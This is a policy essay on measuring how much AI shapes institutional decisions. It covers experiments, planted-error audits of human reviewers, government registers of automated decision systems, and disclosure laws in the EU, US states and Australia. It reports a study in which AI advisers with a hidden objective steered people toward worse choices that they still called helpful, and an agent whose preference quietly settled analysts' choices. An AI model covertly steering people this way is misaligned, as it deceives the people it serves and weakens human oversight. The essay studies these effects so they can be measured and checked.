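The researchers used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. An official who has handled disability claims for 15 years might defer less. But IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, although a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

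Perhaps the most important limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. Agents in ordinary use have no such instruction but may still have preferences. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many offices use the same model, it may push them all in the same direction, which no coin flip will reveal.

The analysts who used AI did better than those who worked without it. Serious errors of method or coding affected the work of 3 of the 50 people with AI and 6 of the 11 without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. Because people chose whether to work without AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But an institution that banned AI advice to keep its decisions human might well make worse ones.

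### Bad advice and frequent overrides

In Anthropic's experiment, following the agent did no obvious harm, because both options were reasonable. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday financial or emotional decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden objective to promote a worse option.

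The advisers with the hidden objective raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Participants were making imaginary personal choices, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officials, who have training and rules to follow. But the results suggest that an approver's satisfaction with a system is weak evidence that its proposals are good.

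Clinicians can also do worse with automated advice. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers. The six most skilled detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used software that marks suspicious areas. Skilled readers had the most to lose from relying on the software because it missed cancers they would have found without it.

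Bail judges, by contrast, often overrule software. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared American judges' overrides with what the algorithm alone would have achieved. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Both groups clearly made these decisions themselves, so a low AI share would be correct for their courts, but it would not measure how good the decisions were.

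Some evidence suggests that expertise makes people more willing to resist an AI's proposals. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, and they completed less as a result. The sample is small, but the trade-off is plausible, and an office that rewards staff for the number of files they close would be encouraging them to delegate more and check less.

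### Approval rates and planted errors

The approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful officials from careless ones. Suppose 20 of the benefits office's 1,000 proposals are wrong. An official who reads every proposal and rejects exactly those 20 approves 98%. A colleague who reads nothing and rejects one proposal in 50 at random also approves 98%, but lets through nearly all the errors.

The office could tell a careful official from a careless one by inserting 50 proposals that it knows to be wrong. The careful official would reject all or nearly all of them, and the careless one would reject about one. The approval rate alone is informative only if the office knows how many proposals are wrong. If 10% were wrong, for instance, an official who approved 98% of all proposals would be approving at least four-fifths of the wrong ones.

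Airports have used this method for many years. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener either flags it or lets it pass. The system then reveals that the weapon was not real and records the result. Real weapons are so rare that a screener's ordinary record would show very little about how many she misses. The inserted images also help keep her alert.

US rules require clinical laboratories that run anything beyond the simplest tests to analyse samples from an outside programme, which grades their answers against the correct results. Staff must handle these samples as part of their regular workload, but they usually know which samples are from the programme, so the results mainly show how well the laboratory performs when staff are being careful. A blind sample, which looks as if it came from an ordinary patient, is a better guide to routine work.

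An office could use both kinds of test to estimate how many proposals its officials actually check. Suppose officials reject 90% of planted errors when they know they are being tested, but only 45% when they don't. If they approve everything they haven't checked, and catch errors in the files they do check at the same rate as in the open test, they are checking about half of their files. AI then settles about 500 of the 1,000 cases, which narrows the estimate of its share to about 50%, from somewhere between zero and 98%.

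The office would have to stop any planted proposal before it took effect, so that an official who missed one didn't cause a wrong payment. It would also need to count how many good proposals officials reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. And it would need to run enough tests. If officials reject 45 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%, which is precise enough to identify officials who approve proposals without checking them, but not to rank two good teams.

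Planted errors can also show whether people treat AI differently from a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. They randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI system, and varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. An office could copy this design to test whether its officials would approve the same flawed proposals from a junior colleague. If so, the officials are careless about approvals in general, and removing the AI wouldn't solve the problem.

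### What planted errors miss

If an office plants many errors, its officials will suspect a test. They may also become more attentive than usual, which would distort the result, because people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Adding 50 files with planted errors to 1,000 real ones in one month would raise the proportion of bad proposals from 2% to nearly 7%. Spreading them over five months would raise it only to about 3%, but the result would take longer. The planted files must also look ordinary, or officials will learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors.

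A commenter on the LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* expects planted errors to catch many failures, but notes that they concentrate on expected failures that are easy to turn into a test. The benefits office can plant a wrong date of birth or a missing document, but not an error that nobody there has thought of, such as a plausible misreading of a rule that affects every self-employed applicant. A high score is therefore evidence that officials read the files, but weaker evidence that they would notice an unfamiliar fault.

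A test with planted errors would also have missed the influence in Anthropic's experiment. As KIberblick points out, a review that checks only for errors won't find this kind of influence, because the decision isn't wrong. An official could reject every planted error and still let the AI settle every case where the rules allow two answers. To measure how often that happens, an office would have to randomly vary which answer the AI proposes. It would be better to do this with copies of closed files, because in live cases the random choice would affect real applicants.

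Even a capable, attentive reviewer may approve a proposal she believes is wrong. If approval takes one click and rejection takes half an hour of written justification, she has reason to save her objections for the worst cases. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers at AI companies to choose between rubber-stamping it and handing the review to more AI agents. They quote one company's admission that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

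The LessWrong commenter adds that an institution may fail to act on a reviewer's correct warning because it worries about liability, or may act too slowly. An official who rejects 95% of planted errors has little real authority if her manager routinely reinstates the proposals. The office should therefore track some planted errors after officials reject them, and record whether anyone reverses the rejection and how long the correction takes.

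## Government registers of automated decision systems

To test its officials with planted errors, an agency must know which of their decisions involve software. Several governments now require their agencies to list such software publicly. California is a useful example of how these lists can be wrong. Its agencies reported no high-risk systems in January 2025 and six in June 2026, including some they had been using for years.

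### What California's agencies must report

California passed Assembly Bill 302 in 2023. The resulting statute, which appears in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires the state's Department of Technology to give legislators an annual inventory of the high-risk *automated decision systems* that agencies use, buy, develop or propose. A system belongs in the inventory if it meets all of these conditions:

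- It relies on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.
- It produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
- The output assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision.
- The system materially affects people.
- The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care, or on criminal justice.

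Software can qualify even if an official makes every final decision, because it only has to assist. But the simplified-output condition probably excludes most software drafting. A program that rates a benefit claim 8 out of 10 for fraud risk meets the condition, but one that writes a ten-page assessment of the same claim may not, even if officials follow the assessment more often than they would follow a score.

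Each entry must describe the decisions the system can make or support, its benefits and alternatives, any research on how well it works, the personal data it uses and the precautions against errors and bias. Agencies don't have to say how many decisions a system contributes to, how many it makes alone or how often staff override it. The statute exempts the courts, the legislature and the University of California, and it doesn't cover local governments or school districts.

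### Why the first count was zero

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) says the department emailed 204 agencies and received 198 replies, none of which reported a high-risk system. The news site CalMatters (2025) pointed out two large omissions. The corrections department was scoring most prisoners on their risk of reoffending. The Employment Development Department had used AI tools from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claimants for fraud, and in late December 2020 it paused payments to 1.1 million of them. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

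Nobody had checked the agencies' replies. California's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that the technology department knew only what agencies reported and that each agency had to interpret the law for itself. In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson recall that they requested the data behind the first report and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

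The form also gave agencies a reason to answer no. If they answered yes, they had to describe their data, research and precautions, and could expect questions from journalists. Agencies that answered no had nothing more to fill in, and Copeland and Glaberson note that they faced no penalty if the answer was wrong.

*“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) lists seven publicly known uses of algorithms that the first report left out. Some critics may have overstated the omissions, since a few of these uses, such as a chatbot for students applying for financial aid, might not meet the statutory definition. Omitting the fraud scores is much harder to justify.

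### The six systems in the second report

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use at three agencies. It also lists a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children, and a discontinued experiment that screened job applications at one university campus.

| System in use | Agency | Output | What follows |
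|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores for a prisoner's needs and a suggested rehabilitation plan | Staff may override it |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Risk score from 1 to 5, based on criminal record, age and gender | A 5 bars the person from community reentry programmes |
| Parole violation and discharge tool | Corrections | A level of sanction, or advice to keep someone on parole or discharge them | Parole agents may deviate if they give reasons |
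| Proctorio | California State University | Rating of a student's behaviour during an online exam | Students may appeal |
| Turnitin's AI detector | California State University | Likelihood that AI wrote an assignment | Staff review flagged work before any discipline |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | High, medium or low fraud risk | Staff review the output and may ask for documents |

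The static risk score has the clearest effect of the six. The corrections department cannot change a score that the software has calculated, and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. A score of 5 therefore determines a prisoner's access to reentry programmes without an official considering the case. People set the policy when they wrote the rule, but nobody then decides whether it suits a particular prisoner.

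The parole tool is the most useful case for measuring influence. An agent who chooses a different sanction from the one the tool recommends must identify factors that justify it, and the department compiles an "Override/Underride Report" to monitor how closely agents follow the tool. The department therefore appears to have the data for an override rate already, but the inventory gives no figures from the report.

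Suppose agents changed 2,000 of 20,000 recommended sanctions, making 1,500 harsher and 500 milder. The override rate would be 10%, though agents might override more often if they didn't have to give reasons. The split would show that agents who disagreed with the tool usually thought it too lenient.

### A check that works in one direction

For the second report, the technology department surveyed 182 agencies. It received 175 responses and excused the other seven, mostly because another agency had answered for them or because the law didn't apply. It then interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Johnson writes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the department attributes the longer list to this closer evaluation.

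Those interviews could confirm or remove a reported system, but they were unlikely to uncover one that an agency had left out. Agencies withdrew seven of the 15 systems they had submitted. The report describes no interviews with the 165 agencies that had submitted nothing. Agencies could add systems after the first deadline, and press coverage of the zero may have encouraged some to do so.

Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. One of the withdrawn systems was a cybersecurity tool, and another was a system at the state science museum whose AI features were switched off. The withdrawal of the Department of Finance's tool for analysing bills is less clearly reasonable. The department concluded that the tool doesn't materially affect any individual or produce a simplified output. That may be correct under the statute, but a cost estimate can help defeat a bill that might have affected millions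 of people.

Some systems are probably still missing. Copeland and Glaberson name two: an assessment that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and a model that predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. The technology department could look for such cases by searching state contracts for vendors of scoring software and asking the agencies that bought it. This search would miss systems that agencies built themselves, but it would have found the fraud tool.

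### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies publish a much longer list, covering AI of all kinds. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives roughly the same total but from 41 agencies. The agency counts may differ because some agencies submitted a form without individual entries.

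The list's growth is hard to measure. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 2024 and Brookings a 69% rise, because they start from different totals for 2024. Part of the rise also has little to do with new uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Leaving NASA out of both years reduces the 69% rise to about 50%.

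OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the instructions from the White House budget office, lists 23 general fields for the reporting form, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its supplier and whether it uses personal data. Nine more fields apply to "high-impact" uses that are fully deployed, covering topics such as testing, staff training and appeals. None of the 32 fields records the number of decisions, the share that AI makes alone or the override rate.

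The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems at other agencies and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public version where the law allows it, though not merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

The "high-impact" label is the closest the inventory comes to measuring AI's influence on decisions. In 2024, agencies had to give extra information about AI that could affect rights or safety if it controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is the "principal basis" for an outcome. An agency whose officials sign every decision can easily argue that the officials, rather than the software, are the principal basis. Yet in Anthropic's experiment with data analysts, the agent's preference determined most choices even though people formally made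 all of them.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label, including FBI tools for triaging threats, while eight others had gained it. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In the FedScoop article, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many harmless uses.

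Even when agencies acknowledge that a use is high-impact, many of their entries are incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of entries for deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about reducing risks.

Unlike California, the federal government has auditors who have examined whether agencies leave AI uses out of their inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service's inventory still didn't include all its uses of AI. These audits cover a few agencies at a time, so nobody has estimated how many uses are missing across the federal government.

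### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in and publish for each tool. It has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. In each record, the public body explains how the tool fits into a wider process, how people review its output and how someone can appeal.

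The template also has a field for the frequency and scale of use, which comes closer to a count of decisions than anything in the Californian or US federal forms. But departments fill it in as free text, so one could write that its tool handles 40,000 applications a year, and another that caseworkers use its tool daily. Only the first answer would help to calculate the share of decisions made by AI, and readers would still need to know how many of those applications the tool itself had decided.

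Australian agencies publish a general statement about their use of AI instead of a record for each system. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a page on a website that tracks these statements, checks the department's statement against the eight items required by the government's standard. These items include the purposes of AI use, whether the public deals with it directly, how the agency monitors it, and a contact address. The department's statement covers all eight, but none of them requires an agency to give any figures.

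The department says that staff check all AI outputs before acting on them. In September 2026 it added a tool that converts scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of child sexual abuse in institutions, into text that computers can read. Staff must compare the text with the original before making any decision. The disclosure is specific and useful, but it doesn't include the number of applications the tool has converted. The department was still developing an internal register of its AI uses. A separate duty under Australia's privacy law to disclose automated decisions starts in December 2026.

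The EU's AI Act will require providers to register high-risk systems in a public database, and public authorities to register their use of them. Entries about policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public can't see. The registered information will include details such as a system's purpose and status, but not how many decisions it makes. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database can't yet show much about how European governments use AI.

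### AI that helps to write the rules

An agency can affect more people with one regulation than with years of individual rulings. US federal agencies must usually publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and give reasons for the final version. AI can draft the text, sort the comments and summarise the arguments. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that using AI in these ways could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

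Software that sorts public comments may control which concerns officials respond to, even when officials write every word of the response. Suppose a proposal attracts 20,000 comments, and software groups them into 30 themes and picks three examples of each. The officials then read 90 comments, or 0.45% of the total. If one engineer has noticed that the rule would make a safety device illegal, and the software files her comment under "cost to business", the officials may never see it.

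The federal inventory could easily miss the use of AI to draft regulations. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI collectively, including writing first drafts of documents and summarising long reports. One entry could therefore cover both a draft invitation to a staff meeting and a draft regulation on drinking water. Agencies must still list high-impact uses separately, but an agency could argue that drafting a rule does not qualify because the AI's draft was not the principal basis for the rule that officials later revised and approved.

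Some policy work appears in the inventory. According to FedScoop, part of the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Few people would have learned of this without the inventory, but readers still need to know how many grants the tool flagged and how often officials disagreed with it.

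Agencies already keep a public file on each regulation, and that file is probably a better place to disclose AI use than an annual list of software. An agency could state there which passages AI drafted, how software sorted the public comments, and how many of the comments a person read. Anyone challenging the regulation in court would then have the information in time to use it.

### Counting systems and counting decisions

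California's inventory gives one entry each to the Thomson Reuters tool and a discontinued experiment at a single university campus. When the employment department used fraud scores in 2020, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people within about a week, but a register would have listed one system both before and after the pause.

The number of entries can even fall as an agency delegates more. If it replaces three small tools that each handle 1,000 cases a year with one platform that handles 100,000, its entries drop from three to one while the number of cases rises more than thirtyfold. The federal total also includes many entries for systems that are not in full use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of entries with information about their stage were pilots or not yet deployed, and FedScoop reported that about 9% of all entries describe uses that agencies have retired.

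Three more fields would make an entry far more informative: how many decisions the system contributed to in the past year, how many took effect without a person reviewing them, and how many of its recommendations staff changed. Most of this information probably already exists for the parole tool. The fraud tool would need a clearer definition of a decision, because the employment department could count every claim the tool scores, every payment staff pause as a result, or every claim they finally reject, and the totals would be very different. Publishing all three totals would show how many people the system inconvenienced and how many it helped to exclude.

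Publishing case counts and override rates would not solve the problem of officials who approve whatever the software proposes, but it would help auditors decide which systems to test first. An auditor with time to test only two systems would sensibly start with a system that handles a million cases and is overridden in only 0.1% of them. The auditor could not identify that system from a register that lists only names.

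### What the registers have achieved, and what they cost

In 2025 the Employment Development Department refused to tell CalMatters whether it was still using the Thomson Reuters tool, saying the answer might help criminals. A year later the state inventory listed the tool as in use and described what it does. The law behind the inventory achieved this disclosure even though it carries no penalties. The federal inventory has also let outside researchers check the government's work by comparing entries, which is how they found the missing safeguards and the 32 lost labels.

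Copeland and Glaberson think that registers do more harm than good. They argue that creating a register means accepting that agencies may automate decisions, and then building an expensive bureaucracy that makes the automated systems seem normal. They also cite New York's police department, which had to disclose its surveillance technology but described it too vaguely for meaningful oversight. They are right that a register can't stop an agency from using a bad system. However, legislators who wanted to ban certain systems would first need to know which agencies had them, and then be able to tell whether those agencies had complied.

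The cost of a register depends on what it requires. Legislative staff in California estimated that a different bill, which would have made agencies assess the risks of their algorithms, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to CalMatters. A list of systems with a few annual figures should cost far less, especially where the software already logs each case.

Small agencies have fewer systems to report but also fewer staff who know what counts as one. The 11 small federal agencies that reported AI uses in 2025 listed 60 in total, about five each, compared with an average of 211 at large agencies. Five forms are easy to fill in, but it is harder to find someone who can recognise AI inside an ordinary software package and who will stay long enough to update the list.

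The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, with seven entries, as MeriTalk reports. Its officials believed until 2023 that they had nothing to report. In 2024 they compiled a list but didn't publish it, and they blamed missing documentation and staff turnover, according to ExecutiveGov. A central team that helped agencies identify their systems would probably make inventories more complete than a longer form would.

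California may not have long to improve its inventory, because the duty to report ends on 1 January 2029. A bill described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 719* (2026) would have extended the duty to 2032 and had no registered opposition. But legislators later replaced the bill's contents with rules on tracking people through internet-connected cars, and it became law in that form in June 2026, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).

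## Laws that say how much AI influence on a decision must be disclosed

Public government registers list the systems an agency uses. Other laws require that people get a notice, an explanation or a human review when software has enough influence on decisions about them. The narrowest of these laws cover only decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part. The broadest, an Australian duty that starts on 10 December 2026, can cover a spreadsheet formula. None of them sets the threshold as a percentage.

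### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. It must then tell people about the automation and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

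For a decision to fall outside the word "solely", guidelines from European data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The authorities reject the literal reading, which would exempt any decision that involved a person. Britain wrote a similar test into its own version of the law in 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

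The EU's Court of Justice addressed a different gap in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to give her the details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. Without the ruling, she might have had no one to ask, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation.

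After this ruling, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a person at the lender signs the decision, depending on how much weight the score carried. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The outcome is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself and its own employee signs, because the bank can then explain both steps, which mostly closes the gap that worried the Court.

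A later ruling covers what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). In February 2025 the Court said that she was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which of her data the firm had used and how. Such a description would explain her score but would not show how often the operator's staff depart from the scores they receive.

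Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated. Uber has appealed.

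In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would make automated decisions easier to justify without changing how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article.

### "Substantial factor" and "materially influence"

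Several American states have tried to cover software that people consult as well as software that decides alone. Colorado's 2024 AI act applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The act defined a substantial factor as an AI-generated factor that "assists in making" the decision and could change the outcome, which would include almost any score that a loan officer reads.

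The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) used the same phrase but replaced "assists in making" with a requirement that the AI's output be the "principal basis" for the decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using the output "without human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention or without meaningful consideration by a human". An AI output therefore had to be close to the only factor in a decision to count as a substantial one.

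Suppose a landlord's software rejects 200 of 500 applicants by itself and scores the other 300 for an agent, who reads every file carefully. AI was a substantial factor in all 500 decisions under Colorado's 2024 wording, but in only 200 under Washington's. If the agent stopped reading the files and just followed the scores, Washington's count would rise to 500 with no change to the software.

Washington's bill also exempted systems intended for "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to the decision. A credit agency could have argued that scoring is such a task, much the same argument that the Court of Justice rejected in SCHUFA's case.

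People who followed the bill closely disagreed about how many uses of AI it would cover. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *Washington state lawmakers to consider controversial automated decision-making bill* (2026), said it would apply to only a small fraction of them, where AI was "a main factor". In a statement opposing the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected that "substantial factor" and "meaningful consideration" were loose enough to cover routine business tools. The privacy group's reading seems closer to the text, but the industry's objection to "meaningful consideration" has merit because the bill left the term undefined. The bill died in the House, where LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026) records the last action on 19 February 2026.

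Colorado's 2024 act never took effect in its original form. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

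The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops "substantial factor" and covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone decides. "Constraining" and "ranking" seem to cover agenda control, such as a hiring tool that passes 40 of 900 applications to a manager. The law exempts tools that only summarise, organise or draft material for a person to review, so it doesn't cover most of the influence AI has through drafting.

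This test is narrower than the 2024 one in one respect, because it replaced "capable of altering" the outcome with "affects the outcome". A lender might argue that the AI didn't affect the outcome because its officer would have refused the loan anyway. Nobody can settle that from the loan file, because it would take a randomised experiment like Anthropic's with data analysts.

Colorado's law still covers a decision that a human has meaningfully reviewed, whereas Washington's bill would have exempted it. After an adverse outcome, the customer in Colorado can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the right training, consider the primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". Regulators elsewhere could borrow most of this demanding definition.

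California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules while drafting them. An early version covered software whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. The final version covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It exempts a business whose reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the result.

### Australia's "key factor"

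Australia uses the test that California dropped. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one. This applies when the program uses a person's personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published its guidance on 30 September. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) refers to programs that "make or inform" such decisions, which is a little broader than the statute because a program can inform a decision without being substantially related to it.

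OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), which the regulator used to consult on the guidance, explains that a program is "substantially" related to a person's decision if it is a key factor in facilitating it, and "directly" related if what the program does has a direct connection with the decision. A Microsoft Excel formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline meets both tests if staff rely heavily on the score to choose whom to answer first. A formula that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth may be directly related to the decision but not substantially.

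In the consultation paper, the regulator also asked about harder cases. In one, staff at a fictional aged-care agency make every final decision but use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible. In another, a job site shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, and a female graduate never sees it. The regulator asked whether that counts as a decision about her. It arguably should, since she lost the opportunity just as she would have if someone had rejected her, but Colorado's law expressly exempts advertising and search.

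According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the guidance covers rule-based software and spreadsheets with automated formulas, and human approval doesn't by itself exempt a decision. If an AI tool assesses staff and recommends annual bonuses, the employer may have to disclose it even if a manager approves the amounts. The relevant factors include how far the manager relies on the output, whether she can override it and how closely the tool fits into the process. In its submission, Governance Institute (2026) had proposed a much narrower rule covering only programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", which it took to mean those that make decisions without human oversight.

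The Act requires organisations to list separately the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds to which programs contribute substantially. Few disclosure rules make this sensible distinction. But organisations can meet the whole duty with a few lines in a privacy policy, and the Act gives people no right to an individual notice or a human review. Western Australia's rules for the bodies it regulates, which started in July 2026, provide for both.

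### One loan under each test

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 personal loans a month. Software scores each customer from personal data, and the score sets the interest rate. An officer signs every agreement and changes the rate in 30 cases, an override rate of 3%.

| Rule | Operative words | Is the loan covered? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, score from a credit agency | Lender "draws strongly" on the score | Probably, if the rate matters enough to the customer | How far the score determines the rate |
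| GDPR, lender's own score | "based solely on automated processing" | Only if the officer's part is a formality | What the officer does before signing |
| Washington's failed bill | "without meaningful consideration by a human" | Only if the officer's part is a formality | What the officer does before signing |
| Colorado from 2027 | "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Probably, if the rate could limit access to credit | How much worse the customer's terms are |
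| Australia | "substantially and directly related to making" the decision | Almost certainly | Whether the score is a key factor |

The rate follows the score in 97% of cases, which is good evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score and that the score is a key factor. But this figure, like any approval rate, doesn't show whether the officers consider each case. To find out, a regulator would want to know how long officers take, what documents they open and whether a changed rate needs a manager's approval.

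Knowing how often the software is wrong would also help. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a tool that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. On 64% of the unsafe days, the beaches stayed open because of wrong predictions, and officials never overrode the tool. An override rate of zero despite so many errors suggests that the officials had little real authority.

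In Colorado, the size of the price difference may matter more than the influence of the software. The law treats a worse price as an adverse outcome only if it is materially worse than what similar customers get and likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access to the service, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. On a $10,000 loan, raising the rate from 7% to 7.5% costs the customer at most $50 a year, which probably wouldn't qualify. Raising it to 29% would cost up to $2,200 a year and might well deter the customer from borrowing. If the price counts as adverse, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. Lenders can use the notices they already send under federal credit law if they add whatever else Colorado requires.

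In a consultation paper, the Australian regulator considered a numerical threshold for price differences. It gave the example of a bookseller charging a man in a wealthy postcode $100 for a book that his friend in the country bought for $35, and asked whether a difference of 5%, 20% or more would be significant. But this threshold would measure how much a decision affects someone, and two lenders could charge the same extra amount with very different degrees of AI involvement.

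### Avoiding coverage with human review

When a law exempts decisions that a person has reviewed, companies have an incentive to add a reviewer. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-studied example of a law that applies only under narrow conditions. Employers that use an automated hiring tool must publish an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions, but the city's rules narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

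An employer can avoid a rule that compares weights and still rely mostly on software. For example, it might give an interview 60% of the weight and a software score 40%, with both marked out of ten. If the interviewers rate everyone 7 or 8 and the software's scores range from 1 to 10, the interview can change a candidate's total by only 0.6 points, while the software can change it by 3.6. The software then largely determines the ranking, but the rule doesn't cover it because the interview officially counts for more.

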